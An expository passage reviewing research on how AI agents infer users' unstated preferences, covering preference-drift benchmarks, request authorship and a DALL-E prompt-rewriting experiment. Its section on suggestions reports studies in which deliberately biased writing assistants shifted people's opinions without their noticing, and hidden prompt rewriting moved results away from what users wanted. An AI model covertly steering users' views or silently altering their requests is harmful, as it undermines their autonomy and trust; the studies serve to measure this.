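An underexpressed detail has a definite answer, but a system can infer it only if it has some evidence of it. With access to the school's records, the agent could count the out-of-state children itself. With partial access, it might become more confident without being right. Suppose it knows only the school's address, and this makes it 97% sure that all the children live in the state. That exceeds the 96% threshold for buying without asking in the earlier example. Skipping the question would be a good policy on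 average, but this teacher does have out-of-state children and would still pay the surcharge. The agent could easily state its assumption beside the price.

Models still won't have access to some facts, because those facts never appear on a screen or because people don't want software to see them. One of Shaikh's participants wished the system had captured things they did on their phone. Another said they would never have installed the system if they hadn't known and trusted the researcher.

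When a detail is indeterminate, the user has no existing preference for a model to find. A model might still predict which option the user would choose after seeing several, but if it acts on that prediction, the user never makes the comparison that would have given them a standard for judging the result. It is plausible that preferences form through such comparisons, and *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research that supports this. However, none of these studies tested whether people who see alternatives end up wanting something a model couldn't have predicted.

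A good model of the user can also include which decisions they want to make themselves. Gumbo inferred that one participant enjoyed planning trips, so it suggested adjustments to a honeymoon without changing the plan itself.

### When circumstances change

A system that relies on a person's past preferences may miss changes in what they want. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, asking them to rate six preferences before and after an experience they had planned. After 17.5% of these experiences, at least two of the six ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale.

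The researchers then generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The models were given five replies and had to choose the one that suited the user's current preferences. Often, one of the other replies matched the old preference. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history, so the scores are lower than they would be in ordinary use.

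All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed, but only by an average of 2.7 percentage points. A smaller test of 200 questions gives stronger evidence that stating a change helps. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6-Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. An interface could collect that sentence by showing users a stored preference and asking whether it still holds.

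Other tests found similar problems. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the best system, GPT-5.5 with written memory, still relied on an outdated preference 25.7% of the time when the user's interest had faded. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether assistants could learn when a user wants them to ask before acting, which can vary by task and change over time. None of the four memory systems or four language models tested adapted reliably.

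### Suggestions that change the request

A system that offers its guesses can influence what people want as well as discover it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the views the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

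In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most didn't realize it. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than prewritten arguments, perhaps because people had in effect written the biased views themselves. The repeated result is encouraging, but a separate team would still need to reproduce it.

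Suggestions can affect people's descriptions as well as their opinions. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when using a positively biased text predictor, and Indian writers described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exoticized terms when using AI.

None of these experiments involved people telling an AI system what to do. Someone who needs a hotel under $360 is unlikely to forget the limit because a suggestion omits it. Suggestions probably have more influence on details the user hasn't decided, because the user has no answer of their own to compare with the suggestion.

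A suggestion can also change a request without changing what the person wants. If the agent offers a button labelled "Buy 56 resident tickets", the teacher may press it because it's quicker than typing. Lam's participants chose an offered goal in 97.8% of cases, which could reflect good guesses, convenience or influence. Researchers could separate these by asking some people to write down their goal before they see the options, and by showing different options to people with similar tasks.

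### Who wrote the request?

In the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed, the user and the software often shaped the request together, but few systems recorded who contributed what. One reason is that most don't store the user's intent as a separate object that people can inspect, so they have nowhere to record this. After several rounds of suggestions and edits, only the combined wording remains, which is enough for the model to produce a result.

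Authorship of a request is also hard to define. If a user picks one of three suggested goals, the choice is theirs, but different suggestions might have led to a different goal. Ram and colleagues count such a request as co-authored. ChatGPT's memories usually contain information that the user supplied and the software selected to keep.

Systems sometimes mistake what a third party wrote for evidence of what the user wants. Shaikh's system read a phishing email in one participant's inbox and concluded, with fairly high confidence, that its contents reflected the participant's interests. The system links each proposition to the observations behind it, which could help someone trace such a mistake. They couldn't trace it in a memory that stored only the conclusion.

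Without a record of who contributed what, people may come to believe that a suggestion was their own idea, which Ram and colleagues call an *induced* intent. They point to CoExploreDS, a tool for exploring design ideas, as one of the few systems that mark who wrote each part. A similar record for the aquarium visit might show that the teacher typed "50 children" and chose flexible entry from two options, but that the agent assumed residency without being told, so the teacher would know to check residency first.

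### Testing the same interface with better models

The experiment that comes closest to a direct test kept the interface the same and changed the model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to use DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts without their knowledge. Each person tried at least ten times to reproduce a target image.

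People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Let *Q*(*m*, *w*) be the average similarity when model *m* receives prompts that people wrote while using model *w*. The total gain is then

[*Q*(3, 2) − *Q*(2, 2)] + [*Q*(3, 3) − *Q*(3, 2)].

Using the better model with the old prompts accounted for 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people writing differently for it. So what users wrote still mattered a great deal. Hidden rewriting of their prompts erased 58% of the improvement, which shows that automatically adding detail can take a request further from what the user wants.

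The experiment took place in December 2023, and a current model would probably rewrite prompts better. Participants could also see exactly what they were supposed to produce, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. Because everyone used much the same chat-style interface, the results can't show whether a better model makes the choice of interface less important.

To answer that, researchers would need to test several interfaces with both an older and a newer model. In an invented example, results from the older model meet 60% of users' conditions with a chat box and 75% with a list of the agent's choices, while results from the newer model meet 80% and 85%. The list's advantage falls from 15 points to 5. Researchers should calculate this separately for each kind of missing detail, because an average could hide a large remaining advantage for facts that only the user knows. They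 should also plant errors in the results to see whether people catch them, since an interface might improve requests but make people less likely to notice a bad result.

None of the studies here made that comparison with real users. In tests of limits on clarifying questions, which used simulated users, GPT-6-Astra asked fewer questions than the older GPT-4.1 on telecom support tasks and gained more from the answers. This suggests that better models may need fewer answers but use them better.
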